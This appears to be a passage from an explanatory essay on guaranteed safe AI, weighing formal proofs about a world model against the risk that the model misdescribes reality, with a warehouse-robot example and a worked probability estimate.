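For the second condition, the theory needs only to be consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Suppose a theory proved that a program never causes a collision, but in the model the program caused one after 500 steps on some input. Anyone could run those 500 steps and write out the result as a proof in the same theory. The theory would then also prove that the program causes a collision, so it would be inconsistent.

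Kang and Kim note that many proofs can share the same verifier and theory, so people can examine both very thoroughly. But engineers have to check separately whether each deployed system matches its model, and an attacker will look for any mismatch.

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the proof is about the model, not the world. A worker who runs at two cells per step can collide with the robot from three cells away, and a box can still fall on someone's foot. The numbers on a certificate can be misleading for the same reason. Suppose a verifier proves that, if the model is right, the chance of an injury in a year is at most one in a million. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance that the model leaves out something important, and that the chance of an injury would then be 10 percent. The overall chance is about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the possibility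 that the model is wrong.

Supporters can answer that the guarantee is explicitly relative to the model, and that a model is much easier to inspect than a neural network. Engineers can also make the model cautious. If it allows people to move two cells per step, the robot has to keep four cells away, and the proof then covers people who run. The robot can also stop whenever its sensors detect something that the model rules out. Testing, the realistic alternative, relies on a similar assumption, that the tests resemble real use. It also misses cases that nobody thought to try, while a proof covers every case in the model.

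This is a good answer for a warehouse, where the important movements are simple and stopping is usually safe. Even there, a monitor would react too late to protect a worker who starts running three cells away. The model can also be too cautious. If it lets people appear in any cell at any moment, the robot could never move. For an AI that writes advice or software for millions of people, the world model would have to cover how those people respond and what they do with the results. Nobody has a model like that, and if someone built one, people would still have to judge whether it was accurate and whether its specification of "harm" was right.
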